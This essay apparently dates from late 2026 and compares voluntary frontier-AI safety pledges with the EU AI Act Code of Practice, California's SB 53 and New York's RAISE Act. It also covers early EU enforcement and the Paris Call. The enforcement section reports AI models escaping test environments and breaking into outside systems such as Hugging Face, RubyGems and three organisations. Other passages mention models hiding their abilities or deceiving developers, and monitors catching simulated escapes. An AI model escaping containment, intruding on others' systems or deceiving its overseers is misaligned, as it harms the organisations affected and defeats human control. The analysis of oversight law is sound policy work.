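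Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise is much weaker than paragraph IV of the Seoul text, which requires a firm that has reached its risk threshold to stop until it can keep the risk below that threshold. Amodei's version lets Anthropic continue without knowing how to make AI safe, as long as it believes that it can find out.

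## How the EU, California and New York turned pledges into duties

The White House promises were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. By December 2026 it covered many of those issues. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, but developers don't have to obey it until 1 January 2027.

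### Three texts and who must obey them

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (broadly, harms that could spread through a whole society), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail, as safety and security commitments for firms that choose to sign. A firm can refuse, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Even for firms that sign, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

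California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and reports on new models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

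New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, and signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban. They also aligned the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

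Both states acted against the wishes of the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In the order, Trump also complained of 50 discordant state standards, but this complaint is less convincing for frontier AI because New York copied California.

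All three texts use the computing power spent on training to determine which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. A firm can work out this number itself, whereas the White House clause depended on a comparison with other models, but the number is only a rough guide to danger. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law.

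### What the laws took from the promises and what they added

| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California | New York | In the White House or Seoul promises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Full text to the EU's AI Office; a public summary only where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Full publication, with some redactions | As in California | Seoul |
| Following it | Required, with a review at least every 12 months | Required | Required | Seoul |
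| Reporting incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours | No |
| Outside assessment | Required before release, with exceptions | The firm must describe how it uses outsiders | As in California | Both, but Seoul only "as appropriate" |
| Acceptable risk | The firm sets criteria and justifies them | The firm sets thresholds | As in California | Seoul |
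| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | No |

The duties to have a safety framework and to follow it come from the Seoul pledges. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers under New York's law must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, which is close to what the Seoul signatories had promised. Testing, reports on new models and the protection of model weights go back to the White House list.

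The duty to report AI accidents to a government is new. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers in California report them to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires.

The Code also gives regulators several things that outsiders had wanted from the Seoul frameworks but often did not get. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the firm confirming its framework. Each revision comes with a log of what changed and why. After putting a model on the market, the firm reviews its own conduct at least once a year, including any breaches of the framework. It must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than its current ones. However, much of this goes only to officials, so the European public may see less than Californians do.

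For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million, or 11 days' sales. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the American maximum for a single violation at $1 million, or 26 minutes' sales for the same company. A small fine can still hurt a company's reputation, but it won't deter a firm that expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release.

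These laws cover the red-teaming, reporting and weight security on the White House list, though the American ones mostly require a firm to describe what it does. A separate article of the AI Act and another California law cover the marking of AI-made content. None of the three texts requires firms to offer bug bounties, study AI's effects on society or help cure cancer. A company could reasonably say that regulation now covers the same ground as the pledges in Europe. This would be harder to argue in the United States, because companies made the promises to the federal government, which has not replaced them with a law of its own.

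### A firm that faithfully follows a weak framework

Suppose a company's framework contains one threshold for biological weapons. The company will add safeguards if its model can guide untrained people through a harmless substitute for making a weapon, without a mistake, in all 50 trials. Its new model succeeds in 45. The company publishes the result and releases the model without adding safeguards, as its framework says it will.

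California's attorney general would probably have no case. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it sets thresholds and reviews its safeguards, but sets no minimum standard for either. A company breaks the law if it omits a required subject, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework, and this company has done none of these. A more careful rival that promised safeguards at five successes but installed them a week late could be fined. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to advise promising less. Publication creates pressure to promise more, because critics can ask why the 50-trial threshold is so high.

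New York would start from nearly the same position, but its Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, has broad authority to make rules under the Act. The department might use that authority to make the company explain its threshold more fully. If it tried to impose a lower threshold, the company would probably argue in court that a law about transparency gives the department no such power.

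The EU could do the most about a company whose risk threshold was much higher than its competitors'. The Code requires a signatory's framework to be "state-of-the-art" and requires the company to justify the criteria by which it accepts risk, so the AI Office could ask it to explain the difference. If the answer was poor, the Office could test the model itself, require safeguards, restrict sales in the EU or seek a fine. Following its own framework would not be a sufficient defence for the company, because the Code also requires it to assess whether that framework is adequate.

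Even so, "state-of-the-art" depends on what other firms do. If every company used the 50-trial threshold, the AI Office would have no better one to point to and would have to argue directly about how much risk is tolerable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers set their own acceptable level of risk under the Code, although they must define it in advance. The regulator can reject a level it finds inadequate, but it has not published one it would accept.

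### What the laws require when no method is reliable

Samwald and colleagues acknowledged that finding the most effective methods for making these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". They wrote that firms will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, but they did not require that the methods work. A firm that runs the best available test may therefore meet the Code's testing requirements even if the test is poor.

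Under the Code, a company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. The company whose monitoring software caught only 94 of 100 simulated escapes, when its threshold was 99, would have to repeat this process until someone found a better way to reduce the risk. It could not put the model on the market in the meantime. The Code thus puts the promise to stop that companies made in Seoul under a regulator's supervision. The company could still choose a lower threshold, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that it was enough.

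The drafters also invoked the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. But in that passage they concluded from it only that firms should consider how fast AI is developing and spreading when they identify risks. They did not write that a firm should hold back a model whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

Neither American law requires a developer to stop. A developer could state in its framework that it knows of no reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities, and release its next model anyway. The statement would be useful to the public, and a false claim to have such a method would be illegal. California's legislators seem to have understood this limit, since they wrote that they intended to create transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

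In one modest attempt to fill gaps in knowledge, SB 53 sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing platform for research on safe and equitable AI. The platform could let academics work on problems that commercial developers have little reason to study.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have a further year to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

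Several incidents soon tested the Act. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI had also failed to file a report that the Act required about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The 2023 pledges did not require firms to report such incidents.

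OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how firms monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

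On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company or fined them over these incidents.

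The companies may have a good defence, because the incidents happened during tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, quotes Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, focused on when something goes on sale, and that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

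The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also thinks OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident, which makes sense only if the Act covers at least some accidents during testing.

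Its case is probably strongest for a model that the company later sold, because the Act clearly applies to that model and the developer's duties include assessing it before release. The exemption is harder to overcome for a model that the company never releases, unless the company's own use counts as putting the model into service. Apollo Research considers the law on internal use uncertain. If the companies win this argument, the law will be weakest when developers first test what a model can do.

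California's law covers developers' internal use of their models more plainly, since a developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from that use. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model generally counts only if someone is injured or killed, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

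Even a successful investigation might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the Code, which both signed, and perhaps restricting models' internet access until the safety problems are solved. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has adequate powers but needs more money, expertise and political support to use them.

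### The Paris Call

While the Commission was considering what to do, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 politicians, company leaders and experts, in Paris and by video, to agree on another voluntary text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared on 9 November and cites the Seoul commitments as part of the work it builds on.

Developers who signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, so they have promised to act at a stage where the AI Act may not apply to them.

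The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Under the full text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A firm that has never allowed outside testing could claim to keep this promise without changing anything. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this achieves little in a country that has no such standards. On incidents, they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

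The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, because Sakana AI is missing. The Dutch copy also includes verification, which the Canadian copy omits, among the areas where results are urgent, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

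Macron argued that AI was advancing rapidly and posed "real risks to our collective security". Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero supported the declaration, as did SaferAI, whose researchers had rated the companies' own safety frameworks poorly. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

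CeSIA is right that nothing in the declaration would make a reluctant company change its behaviour, since it sets no deadlines or penalties. Its most useful part may be the plan for common evaluation methods and a public collection of test results, because regulators in Brussels, California and New York all need better tests than they have. That plan would require years of technical work, and the declaration names no budget for it and no one to lead it.

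### Whether promises led to law or delayed it

In 2023, supporters of voluntary promises expected them to prepare the way for regulation, and the wording of the laws partly supports that view. Legislators can more easily require a safety framework when a dozen companies have already written one, because those companies can hardly say it's impossible. California turned the central Seoul promise into a legal duty within 16 months, which is quick for legislation on a new technology.

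The EU's law is weaker evidence for this view. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House list, so the promises cannot have prompted it. But they seem to have influenced the Code, whose first commitment is to adopt a safety framework.

Critics say that governments used promises as a substitute for law. In a column in Deccan Herald about the Paris summit of February 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued that the summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul commitments into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. Governments did not do this, but a summit cannot pass laws, and they might have done no more if the companies had never promised anything.

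The federal government is the critics' best example. President Biden followed the White House list with an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that when Newsom signed SB 53, he still referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". But Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, and promises about frontier AI didn't cause that failure.

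The evidence is stronger that the promises affected what the laws contain. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it four months after the Seoul summit. New York's legislature passed a similar ban the following year, and Hochul negotiated its removal. The laws both governors eventually signed were much closer to what the companies had already promised in Seoul.

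Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out large and expensive models whatever people used them for, and Hochul wanted a more specific law. Neither governor gave the Seoul commitments as the reason for dropping the bans. But the commitments gave both states a milder alternative that the industry had already accepted, which probably made the bans easier to drop. Without that alternative, the governors might have had to choose between a ban and no law, and it is far from clear that they would have chosen the ban.
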